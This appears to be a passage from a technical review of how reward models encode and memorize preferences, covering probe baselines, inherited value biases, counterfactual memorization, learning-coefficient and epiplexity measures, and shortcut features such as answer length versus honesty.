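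On the obedience scale, the probe for Google's gemma-2-9b-it was 96.7% accurate, but 90.0% of the items had the same label. The probe got 58 items right, while always guessing that label would have got 54. On the other scale, which runs from sacred to secular values, the probe for T-lite, a Russian chat model, was 93.3% accurate. Always guessing the most common label would have been only 53.3% accurate there, so the probe got 24 more items right than guessing would.

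The margin over the baseline is also a limited measure, because gemma's probe could have gained at most 10 points. It removed four of the six errors that guessing would make, which is a large share but very few items. Didenko and colleagues also chose the best layer on the same data splits they used to report accuracy, so all the margins are probably somewhat too high.

MRMBench has the same problem on a larger scale. In its training data, 86.6% of the complexity labels are "basic" and 75.2% of the verbosity labels are "succinct". Huo and colleagues do not give the shares for the test data, but some of their results hint at them. These are accuracies on the easy version, in percent:

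| Quality | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline) | QRM-LLaMA-3.1-8B-v2 | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B (baseline) | RM-Gemma-2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 80.4 | 86.5 | 90.9 | 68.7 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness | 66.3 | 69.8 | 71.1 | 60.1 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 69.4 | 70.3 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 74.5 |
| Coherence | 67.0 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 64.9 | 72.5 |
| Complexity | 89.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 88.4 | 90.9 |
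| Verbosity | 79.1 | 79.9 | 82.2 | 74.2 | 82.2 |
| Average | 75.2 | 77.9 | 79.6 | 69.2 | 74.4 |

The scores in the last column look like those of a probe that gives every response the same label. A reward model built on a different base, OpenLLaMA 3B, has almost exactly the same six scores. A third, UltraRM-13B, has nearly the same six scores in a different order, which may be a misprint. RM-Gemma-2B scores 54.5% on harmlessness in the easy version and 45.5% in the hard version. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one probe always gave the label "harmful" and the other always gave "harmless".

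If this inference is right, guessing averages about 74.4% on the easy version, and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scores less than a point higher. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B beats guessing by 36 points on harmlessness but by no more than 0.2 points on anything else. The best scores for 8-billion-parameter reward models on helpfulness and correctness are 75.3% and 77.2%, both about three points above guessing, with a sampling error of about 1.4 points. The benchmark therefore gives strong evidence that reward models encode harmlessness in an easily readable form, but much weaker evidence that they encode the other five qualities this way.

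A probe can score below the guessing level even when the vectors contain the relevant information. Huo and colleagues partly balanced the training classes, and the test classes seem less balanced. A probe trained on the more balanced data will predict the rare class more often, which can lower its test accuracy. Reporting accuracy separately for each class would show whether the information is present. So would a codelength, if it is compared with that of a code based on the label frequencies.

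### Subtracting the base model

When a probe predicts a quality from a reward model's vectors with accuracy well above chance, the base model's vectors may already have encoded that quality. The same probe therefore has to be run on the base model too, and only the difference in accuracy can be attributed to preference training.

By that standard, preference training probably did make harmlessness easier to read in the Llama family. On harmlessness, QRM-LLaMA-3.1-8B-v2 is 6.1 points above LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, and GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B is 10.5 points above. The gains on the other five qualities are between 0.8 and 4.8 points. Some of this could come from probes that predict the common label more often.

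Subtracting Gemma-2-2B's score from RM-Gemma-2B's can be misleading when the probe itself fails. RM-Gemma-2B scores 14.2 points lower on harmlessness but 5.2 points higher on average. If the probe gave only one label per task, these differences don't show that preference training made the model worse at recognizing harm or better at judging quality. The two models also may not share a base, since their names indicate that Gemma-2-2B belongs to the second generation of Gemma models and RM-Gemma-2B to the first.

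Another result confirms that some of the probes missed information. RM-Mistral-7B scores 67.3% on harmlessness in the easy version and 79.3% in the hard one. The hard version differs only in splitting the harmful class in two, so merging the hard probe's two harmful labels would give at least 79.3% on the easy version, 12 points more than the probe trained for it. Short training is one likely cause, because a single pass through the harmlessness data in batches of 128 is only about 95 updates, and how many a probe needs depends on the scale of the vectors. Differences between a reward model and its base are safer to interpret after both probes have trained to convergence.

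Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, made a cleaner comparison in November 2026. They fine-tuned two chat models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, into reward models on 95,017 preference pairs. They then froze them and trained five linear probes to predict scores for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. Two larger language models supplied the scores for 18,800 responses. To rank new responses, the method averages the five probes. Wang and colleagues ran the same procedure without the preference training, and also tested the reward models' own scores. These are average accuracies over four benchmarks, in percent:

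| What ranks the responses | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probes on the model before preference training | 64.68 | 66.00 |
| Probes on the reward model | 66.02 | 68.06 |
| The reward model's own score | 61.25 | 62.46 |

Preference training added 1.3 points at the smaller size and 2.1 at the larger. Random choice would average roughly 44% on these benchmarks, so the probes had more than nine-tenths of their advantage over chance before any preference training. The probes on the pretrained models even ranked responses better than the finished reward models did, but that comparison is unfair because the probes learned from detailed scores by strong models, while the reward models learned only from which response won. The first two rows differ only in preference training, and they suggest that most of what a linear probe can read about response quality is present before that training.

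Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct serve as the models "before preference training", but they are chat models that their developers had already tuned to give good answers. Comparing a reward model with them isolates the effect of the reward model's own training pairs. Finding out what came from pretraining alone would also require probing the raw pretrained model.

Preference training can also teach a reward model to prefer honesty even when probe results differ little between the reward model and its base. The base model has no reward head. If its vectors already separate honest from dishonest answers, training may only need to align the head's weights with the direction that separates them, which leaves the vectors unchanged.

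### Values that come from the base model

A reward model can inherit preferences from its base model, as well as information that probes can read. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They studied scores instead of activations. They gave each reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer.

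The researchers turned these rankings into a measure of values using word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list divides words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family"). Across 27 positive versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed across 27 negative versions, which asked about the worst thing ever, as expected if the rankings reflect values and not just a general tendency to rank certain words highly. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

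On average, both the Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the language models underneath. The probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to agency and communion words showed it, both in the chat versions and in the raw pretrained ones. They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward in its own right. This is DPO's implicit reward, with one model as the policy and the other as the reference. But the ratio of their probabilities can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted its logarithm by the average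 probability:

score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. Among more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the lowest, apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma model (2 to 27 billion).

The ten public reward models had different developers and training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed early on, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. In runs using between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000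 pairs to reduce it substantially. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs.

Preference data can therefore override an inherited value, but the honesty example has only 1,000 pairs. The evidence also comes mostly from one-word answers and two broad values, and how a reward model scores single words may not predict how it scores long responses. But the preference data can't have caused the difference in the controlled runs, because both models were trained on the same data.

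A developer could use the same design to find out what a set of preference pairs teaches, by training reward models on those pairs from two or three different bases and measuring the preference for honesty in each base and each reward model. If the preference rises by a similar amount from every base, the pairs are the likely cause. If it is strong only in reward models whose base already favoured honesty, the pairs taught much less than one would infer from the finished model alone.

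### Reading a named head

Some reward models have labeled heads. ArmoRM, from 2024, has 19, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. According to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), its developers froze an existing Llama-3 8B reward model and fitted the heads to its vectors by linear regression, so the heads are linear probes built into the finished model. A separate network sets the weight of each head based on the prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for inspecting reward models, warns that ArmoRM has no single reward direction because the effective direction changes with the prompt.

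ArmoRM also shows a limit of MRMBench. Its six scores on the hard version are identical to those of FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM-v0.1, which appears to be the reward model it was built from. Everything ArmoRM added comes after the vectors, so a probe on the vectors can't distinguish the two models.

An informal 2026 audit measured how often each head gave the preferred response the higher score. The stated criterion for passing was at least 65% accuracy, with a positive and statistically significant difference in scores. Only one of the 19 heads passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, while 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 on pairs from HelpSteer2.

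These counts exaggerate the contrast. With 800 pairs, the sampling error is under two points, so a head that failed on HH-RLHF at 61% was still clearly better than chance. The count of 18 also seems to rest on a looser rule, since several of the heads it includes score below 65%. The accuracies of individual heads are more informative. Five have the same names as the ratings in HelpSteer2, which allowed the audit to build targeted pairs, where the two responses differ by at least two points on one rating and by at most one on the others:

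| Head | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, all ratings | HelpSteer2, targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The verbosity head was the same in all three columns, but the columns measure different things. In the targeted pairs, the "right" response is the one people rated as more verbose, so 95.0% means the head tracks verbosity very well. In HH-RLHF, the right response is the one annotators preferred for any reason. If they preferred the shorter response in 61% of pairs, a perfect measure of length would score 39%. A developer who tested the head only on HH-RLHF might have concluded that it was broken.

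The choice of pairs may have added to this. The audit used the first 800 pairs in HH-RLHF instead of a random sample, and annotators judged part of that dataset for harmlessness. In that part, the preferred response is often a short refusal, which a working helpfulness head could well score lower. A head's accuracy on a dataset depends on both the head and the reasons behind the labels. To learn what a head measures, a developer needs pairs in which the quality it is named for varies and other qualities stay nearly constant.

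Editing responses is a more direct way to get such pairs. Wang and colleagues had a language model edit 200 good responses to damage one quality at a time, and people checked the edits. In each set of edits, the probe score for the damaged quality fell the most. But the probes were far from independent. Edits that made responses less clear lowered the clarity score by 0.93 points on a five-point scale and the compliance score by 0.86. Edits that targeted compliance itself lowered the compliance score by only 0.63. So a low compliance score from this model could mean that a response ignored its instructions, or that it followed them but was unclear.

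## Measuring memorization without a probe

A probe's results depend on its design and reflect only the vectors the researcher gives it. Researchers can also study memorization without a probe. They can train reward models with and without a given preference pair and compare how the models rank its two responses, or estimate how much information training put into the weights.

### Leaving pairs out of training

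A reward model that has learned a rule covering a pair should rank it correctly even if the pair was missing from its training data. If the model can only get the pair right by memorizing it, it should fail without it. Counterfactual memorization (CM) is the difference between the two situations:

CM = TM − TG

Training memorization (TM) is the average probability that reward models trained on a pair assign to the annotator's choice. Testing generalization (TG) is the same average for reward models trained without that pair.

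The invented numbers below show what this would look like in the honesty example. Each cell gives TM, TG and CM:

| Pair in the training data | Model relies on length | Model relies on honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest answer is longer | 0.95 / 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.90 / 0.05 |
| Honest answer is shorter | 0.90 / 0.15 / 0.75 | 0.95 / 0.90 / 0.05 |
| Annotator chose a short, dishonest answer by mistake | 0.90 / 0.10 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.10 / 0.80 |

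Most of the 1,000 pairs belong in the first row, so the average score would be low for both models. The high-scoring pairs are the useful ones because they are exceptions to whatever rule the model learned, and what they have in common is a clue to that rule.

CM alone can't distinguish a pair that reward models rank correctly whether or not they trained on it from one that they get wrong in both cases, since 0.95 − 0.90 and 0.15 − 0.10 both equal 0.05. Verhoeven and colleagues, who applied CM to reward models in July 2026, therefore plot every pair on a memorization map, with TM on the horizontal axis and TG on the vertical. Pairs that a general rule covers lie near the top right corner, and memorized pairs lie near the bottom right.

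### Twenty-five reward models per dataset

Verhoeven and colleagues used 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of COMMUNITY. PRISM's roughly 1,400 users scored each response from 1 to 100. COMMUNITY's 770 users only picked the best of four responses, so each turn gives three pairs. All four responses came from the same model.

For each dataset, they drew 25 overlapping subsets and trained a reward model on each, starting from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Each pair was in 20 subsets and left out of five. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here about 2% of the total.

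Validation accuracy was best after one pass over the data, but they trained for three to study memorization beyond that point. By the end, accuracy on unseen pairs had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. A reward model trained for the normal single pass would probably memorize less. Full fine-tuning might increase memorization, since most earlier studies found that methods like LoRA memorize less at the same level of performance.

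On both maps, most pairs lie near the top right corner, and pairs with high CM are rare. But five runs give only a rough estimate of TG. If the probability for a pair typically varied by 0.2 from run to run, its CM would have a standard error of about 0.10.

The subsets include or exclude whole users, so a reward model trained without a particular pair was also trained without that user's other pairs, about 40 in PRISM and 180 in COMMUNITY. Some of the gap between TM and TG may therefore come from learning the user's tastes, which is a kind of generalization. Verhoeven and colleagues found that CM varies much more among one user's pairs than between users, so differences between users are unlikely to explain most of the pattern, though they could still raise the average.

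To check whether model size affected the results, they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, using eight training runs that included each pair and two that left it out. TM was slightly higher and TG barely changed. The estimates for individual pairs correlated strongly between the two sizes, and the same kinds of features predicted CM. The check doesn't cover models above 10 billion parameters, which include many of the leading reward models.

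Counterfactual memorization averages over many models, so it describes a dataset and a training recipe. A developer can't compute it for a reward model that someone else trained without the training data and the budget to train many copies. Comparing the codelengths of seen and unseen pairs requires only one trained model and a record of which pairs it saw.

### What predicted memorization

To find out which pairs the reward models memorized, Verhoeven and colleagues described each one by the differences between its two responses. Automatic tools labelled 84 features per response, such as length, politeness and refusal, and the datasets supplied facts about users and writers. A small neural network then predicted TM, TG and CM from these features. Its R², the share of the variation that it explained on pairs it had not trained on, was:

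| Dataset | TM | TG | CM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| COMMUNITY | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

CM is harder to predict partly because a feature that affects TM and TG equally has no effect on the difference between them. Noise from the five held-out runs probably also contributes. Between 60% and 70% of the variation in CM remains unexplained.

They then used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features that went into it. The next table gives the average size of each group's contribution to TM, TG and CM, in that order. Only the relative sizes matter:

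| Feature group | PRISM | COMMUNITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which model wrote each response | 0.47 / 0.44 / 0.45 | same writer throughout |
| How strongly people preferred the winner | 0.35 / 0.11 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.38 / 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 / 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.20 / 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviours | 0.12 / 0.25 / 0.13 | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.04 |
| Facts about the user | 0.06 / 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.28 / 0.50 / 0.19 |

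Verhoeven and colleagues stress that these are associations. Showing that a reward model memorizes a pair because of its length would require changing the length, or the model's internal representation of it, and measuring the effect.

### Memorizing the easy pairs

In PRISM, the user margin is the difference between the scores a user gave the two responses. As the margin grew, TM rose steadily, while TG hardly changed except at the extremes. The reward models became very confident about clear-cut preferences in their training data, but on unseen preferences they did little better when the choice was clear-cut. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorization. They argue that an ideal reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorize only subtle or controversial ones.

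One reason for doubt is that some of the rise in TM may be a direct effect of the PRISM training loss, which included the margin and so gave the model information about which pairs have a large one. Llama 2's developers, who had used a similar term, reported that it helps on clearly different responses and hurts on similar ones.

The COMMUNITY loss had no such term, and margin was still the strongest predictor there. But COMMUNITY users gave no scores, so the researchers estimated the margin from how much different users agreed about the same responses. If two users make opposite choices between the same two responses, a reward model that receives only the text can't give the two labels an average probability above 0.5. TM must therefore be lower where users disagree, whatever the model memorizes.

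It is also debatable whether a reward model should memorize close calls. On a 100-point scale, a user who scores one response 71 and the other 70 may have no real preference, in which case the model would be memorizing noise. Memorizing close calls is useful only if they reflect subtle differences the user would notice again.

### Memorizing who wrote the answer

In PRISM, the writer was the strongest predictor of CM, although the reward models had no access to the writers' identities and must have picked up on style. Their ranking of the writers agreed closely with the users' ranking (rank correlation 0.81 to 0.85). When users preferred a low-ranked writer's response to a high-ranked writer's, the reward models did somewhat worse on seen pairs and much worse on unseen ones. They had apparently learned to favour certain writers and memorized the exceptions.

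Since users preferred some writers to others, this shortcut improves accuracy on new PRISM pairs. It would be much less useful in RLHF, where the reward model usually compares responses from a single policy. When both responses in a PRISM pair came from the same model, the reward models did worse, especially on the pairs they had trained on.

In COMMUNITY, CM was high for users whose education ended at secondary school or earlier. Their English and topics did not differ noticeably from other users', but nearly all of them came from a second recruitment wave, which supplied 13% of the users. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorized this trait through the users' prompts and preferences.

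A simpler explanation is also possible. If these users had unusual preferences, or chose more carelessly, a model trained mostly on other people would predict their choices badly and would have to memorize their pairs one by one. CM would then be high even if the model could not recognize the group. To test this, a researcher could train a probe to predict the recruitment wave from the prompt alone.

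### Memorizing exceptions to a shortcut

The length and complexity features had about twice as much effect on unseen pairs as on seen ones. When the preferred response was longer or more complex, CM was low because the reward models would have ranked the pair correctly anyway. When it was shorter or simpler, the models had to memorize the pair. The left-hand column of the honesty table shows this pattern. Verhoeven and colleagues call it overgeneralization, since the model falls back on the simple rule whenever it has no stored exception.

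Compliance showed the same pattern. The reward models readily favoured responses that did what the user asked, but had to memorize cases in which the user preferred a refusal. In PRISM, disclaimers were also associated with high CM. This matters for the honesty example, where the better answer often includes a caveat, for example that a drug trial was small.

Sycophancy had little overall association with CM, except in pairs where only the preferred response accepted the user's framing without question. CM was high for these pairs in both datasets because reward models that had not trained on them did markedly worse on them. The models therefore do not seem to have learned a general preference for adopting the user's framing, even though some users liked it. GPT-4.1 nano labelled which responses accepted the framing, and its mistakes would weaken or distort the association.

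In a second analysis, the researchers looked for relevant features without naming them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector with a few active features, on the differences between the two responses' vectors. They also trained it to predict the pair's region of the memorization map, and GPT-5 described the resulting features. In PRISM, the region with high TM and low TG contained pairs whose preferred response was brief, sometimes a single word. The top right region contained long, neutral responses that complied fully.

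This supports the finding about length but is weaker evidence than the regression. Before the researchers added the prediction task, they had trouble reproducing features from an earlier study, and many of their own features were nearly identical. In COMMUNITY, where one model wrote everything, the regions were hard to tell apart.

### A second pass over the same data

Memorization had a more dramatic effect on the reward models for Command A, a commercial language model. They tended to memorize heavily, and their performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. The developers therefore trained them in two stages, first with a single pass over about 4 million lower-quality examples and then on about 350,000 better ones.

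They published no accuracy figures for the collapse, so it is hard to compare with the two- or three-point drop Verhoeven and colleagues saw after two extra passes. LoRA may have protected the smaller models. The results consistently show that repeating preference data makes reward models worse on new pairs, which helps explain why most developers stop after one pass.

Command A's developers also replaced hard labels with soft ones, such as 0.999 for the most reliable pairs and 0.5 for ties. With a hard label of 1, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the score gap widens, so a model can always lower its loss by becoming more confident about a pair it already ranks correctly. With a label of 0.999, the loss is lowest at a gap of 6.9 and rises beyond it. Soft labels might therefore reduce the incentive to memorize easy pairs, though nobody seems to have measured their effect on counterfactual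 memorization.

### How precisely the weights must be set

Another approach is to measure the trained weights themselves. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a network can reach the same loss by memorizing its data, which uses a relatively large fraction of its weights, or by finding a general solution, which uses a smaller fraction. It measures complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ.

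Imagine changing a trained network's weights slightly in every possible way and keeping only the settings that raise the loss by at most ε. The volume V of these settings depends on ε roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant. The full formula has another factor, but it changes more slowly. Halving ε shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, and pointing to a region that is 2^λ times smaller takes λ more bits. The coefficient is therefore the number of extra bits needed to describe the weights each time the tolerated loss is halved.

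In a network with two weights, a and b, whose best values are both zero, λ depends on how the loss rises as the weights move away from zero. If the loss rises by a² + b², both weights matter and λ is 1. If it rises by a², b can take any value and λ is 1/2. If it rises by a⁴, a can also vary near zero with little effect on the loss, and λ falls to 1/4. A network with d weights has λ = d/2 if the loss rises quadratically in every direction, but real networks are highly redundant. For example, a reward model's loss does not change when a constant is added to every score, so specifying that constant takes no bits.

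Urdshals and colleagues prove a theorem connecting λ to description length. They construct a two-part code for n examples that takes about λ log n more bits than a code based on the true distribution of the data. The classical result for simpler models has d/2 in place of λ. The theorem assumes independent examples and a network that can represent the true distribution exactly.

Nobody can calculate λ directly for a large network. The standard estimate adds noise to the weights while pulling them back towards their trained values, and measures how much the loss rises on average:

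estimated λ = nβ · (average loss near the trained weights − loss at the trained weights)

Here n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the loss restrains the noise. In theory, the estimate should not depend much on β, but in practice it is sensitive to it. For Pythia language models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, the estimates were only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues consider unrealistic. They therefore compare estimates only between checkpoints of one model, with the same settings.

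Their main experiment tested whether these estimates track how far a network can be compressed. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of values and found the fewest values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Networks with a higher estimated λ needed more values, and the relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training, with R² of at least 0.98.

The R² makes the support for the theory look stronger than it is. The fits leave out some checkpoints. They also use the number of values, whereas the theory predicts a straight line for its logarithm, the number of bits per weight. The two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. In most of the models, λ rose smoothly during training, so anything else that grew with training would also have correlated with compressibility. The curves look similar when the researchers plot the number of values against training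 steps.

Other compression methods gave more mixed results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, networks with a higher λ were mostly harder to compress, but the largest model levelled off late in training. Removing attention heads gave results too irregular to compare with λ.

### What the coefficient could show about preferences

A developer could train two reward models from the same base on the same texts, one with honesty labels and one with random labels, and estimate λ for each. If memorizing requires more precisely set weights, the second model should have the higher λ. The developer would have to estimate λ from the loss on the training pairs, because memorizing random labels does not lower the loss on new pairs.

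Each estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end graphics processor, so several repeats would be practical. But there is no evidence yet that the method works for this purpose. Urdshals and colleagues studied pretraining and say that their framework does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

The theory also suggests when a shortcut would win. Two solutions to the same task have total codelengths of about

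n · L + λ · log₂ n

where L is the loss per example in bits. Suppose the length rule leaves 0.47 bits per pair and the honesty rule 0.19, as in the earlier example with some mislabelled pairs, and suppose honesty has a λ that is 20 higher. The length rule then has the shorter total code up to roughly 700 pairs, and the honesty rule beyond that. The figure of 20 is invented, but the trade-off is the same one that Marty and colleagues observed with images of digits, where networks switched clues as the dataset grew. Theorists understand this switching well for Bayesian learning. For networks trained in the usual way, the evidence is only experimental.

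A low λ would therefore be no evidence of honesty, since the length rule has the lower value here.

### Separating structure from noise

Epiplexity is a measure of how much a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines it with a two-part code. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimizes

length of P + expected bits to encode the data with P

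The epiplexity is the length of P* and measures the structure in the data. The time-bounded entropy is the expected number of bits that remain and measures whatever looks random to this learner. For preference data, the program would predict labels from the prompts and responses, so it would not have to describe the texts.

Cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule, illustrate the difference between epiplexity and entropy. The researchers trained language models to predict a row after 48 steps. Under one rule, the models quickly learned to predict it perfectly, so epiplexity and entropy were both low. Under another, they learned nothing, so epiplexity was low and entropy was high. Under a third, they could partly learn the patterns, and epiplexity was high.

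Applied to 1,000 preference pairs, the definition suggests the following values:

| How the labels arise | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A coin flip | near zero | 1,000 bits |
| The longer answer wins | low | near zero |
| The honest answer wins | probably higher | near zero |
| The honest answer wins, with 3% random mistakes | about the same | 194 bits |

The first row shows that epiplexity measures the structure in a dataset, which can differ from what a particular network stored. A network could memorize all 1,000 coin-flip labels, but the best program for random labels gives each one a probability of 0.5.

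The easiest way to estimate epiplexity is to measure the loss on each new batch before training on it, subtract the final loss, and add up the differences. This sum is the regret from the online code, computed for the whole network instead of a probe. Calculating it takes almost no extra work if the developer has kept the loss curve. A proper estimate takes many runs, because the definition requires finding the best model size and training settings within the time limit.

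Like the regret of a probe, this estimate counts memorized coin flips as structure if the final loss is measured on the training pairs. Using the loss on unseen pairs, as excess description length does, avoids this. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* acknowledges that the difference between training and test losses could matter when a model overfits, and treats the estimate as a rough way to rank datasets.

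### A code that does not charge for noise

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe a more rigorous method, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* also uses. It involves a teacher, usually a model that trains on the real data, and a student that learns from the teacher. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of possible training examples from its own predictions, and the teacher picks one in such a way that the choice follows the teacher's distribution. The receiver has an identical copy of the student and can generate the same list, so the sender transmits only the number of the chosen example. This takes about

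KL(teacher, student) bits

plus a small overhead. The receiver can rebuild the trained student from these numbers alone.

The method was developed for models that generate text or images, but a reward model also assigns a probability to each possible label, so the same calculation should work for preferences. Suppose the teacher gives response A a 90% chance of winning and the student gives it 60%. The requential code then uses about 0.33 bits to convey a label from the teacher, whereas an ordinary online code uses 0.80. Once the student also reaches 90%, the requential code uses no bits, while the online code still uses 0.47 per label. Inconsistency among annotators therefore does not keep adding to the length of the requential code, as it did with the codes discussed earlier.

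The bound that Qiu and colleagues prove includes an overhead of at most 2 · log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits per step, which matters more for preferences than for text. The overhead is negligible for a batch of a million tokens, but for a batch of 100 preference pairs at 0.33 bits each, it could add about 15 bits to a total of 33 bits.

A developer can measure the code's length without transmitting anything. This takes about twice the memory and 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training, or 1.33 times the computation if the developer already has the teacher's checkpoints. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports a larger slowdown in practice, of two to ten times compared with the loss-curve method.

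Qiu and colleagues also explain why the size of a compressed weight file is a poor measure of what a model has learned. A network trained on only a few examples must have a short description, even if it has billions of weights, but methods that round the weights still need some bits for each one. In the honesty example, storing a reward model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each takes 32 billion bits, of which the 1,000 labels can have contributed at most 1,000.

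Their code predicts that models gradually overfit when they train on the same data several times. This fits the small accuracy losses in the PRISM and COMMUNITY experiments better than the sudden collapse that Command A's developers saw. But the prediction is about generative models, and a reward model that learns one bit per pair may behave differently.

### More structure is not a better value

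There is some evidence that data with more structure produces models that transfer better. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* compares two ways of writing down chess games, one with the moves before the final board position and one with the position first. The second has higher epiplexity. Models trained on either format were about equally good at chess puzzles, but those trained on the second were more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

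Epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of its content, so higher epiplexity does not guarantee that a reward model has learned generalized values. A reward model trained on PRISM could learn to recognize the styles of 21 writers and rank them. That would probably take more bits than learning to prefer longer answers. It might also take more than learning to prefer honest ones, if the pretrained model already represents honesty and training only has to attach a reward to it. A developer who chose the preference dataset with the highest epiplexity could therefore pick one that teaches a reward model to recognize writers.

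## Shortcuts that are simpler than the value

A short description of what a reward model has learned is no better evidence of good values than a long one. A preference for longer answers is simpler to describe than honesty, which depends on what is true, what the writer could have known and how a reader would understand the words. If training tends to produce rules with short descriptions, it will produce a preference for length wherever length fits the labels almost as well as honesty does. A developer who treated a short description as evidence of a general value would then be most confident about the reward models with the crudest rules.

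The objection is strongest for a model with no pretraining. A pretrained language model already represents many properties of text, so a property that is hard to define from scratch may still be easy for it to learn. The objection then depends on how easily the model can learn honesty compared with length. Researchers call this ease extractability, and have used codelength to predict which of two features a fine-tuned model will rely on.

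### Predicting which feature a model will use

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, started from the puzzle of why BERT used a worse feature when a better one was available. After fine-tuning to decide whether one sentence implies another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the words are the same. In the training data, 90% of the examples with such overlap were labeled as implication. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy.

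To study such cases, they define a target feature t, which always determines the correct label, and a spurious feature s, which usually occurs with it. Most training examples have both features or neither. Counterexamples have s without t, and their share of the training data is the evidence against the shortcut. The online codelength for detecting each feature measures its extractability, which gives the ratio

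relative extractability = MDL(s) / MDL(t)

A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract than the shortcut. These codelengths come from classifiers trained by updating the whole network, not just a probe on frozen vectors, so the ratio reflects how quickly fine-tuning can pick up each feature.

In a test with a small recurrent network and sequences of ten numbers, the shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, its code was 1.26 times as long as the shortcut's, and the network made no errors once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the data. When the target was that the first and last numbers match, its code was about a thousand times as long as the shortcut's, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the data contradicted the shortcut.

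Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained language models on 20 sets of generated English sentences. The targets were grammatical rules, such as subject-verb agreement, and the shortcuts included sentence length, tense and particular words. For each set, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model became almost perfect. Models generally needed a smaller share when the target was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation between this share and the ratio was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, models tended to use it even if the two features always occurred together and so predicted the labels equally well.

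For two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, the shortcut's codelength alone predicted nearly as much as the ratio, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.73. The correlations for the target's codelength alone were only 0.44 and 0.14. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 20 datasets, but they suggest that a developer should measure the suspected shortcuts at least as carefully as the value.

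Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to favour a feature. Some other factor might make the feature both easy to extract and more likely to be favoured. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) distinguishes learning to extract a linguistic feature from learning a bias towards using it, and concludes that pretraining can teach such a bias, but only with abundant data. An honest reward model is therefore more likely, but not guaranteed, when honesty is easy to extract from the base model.

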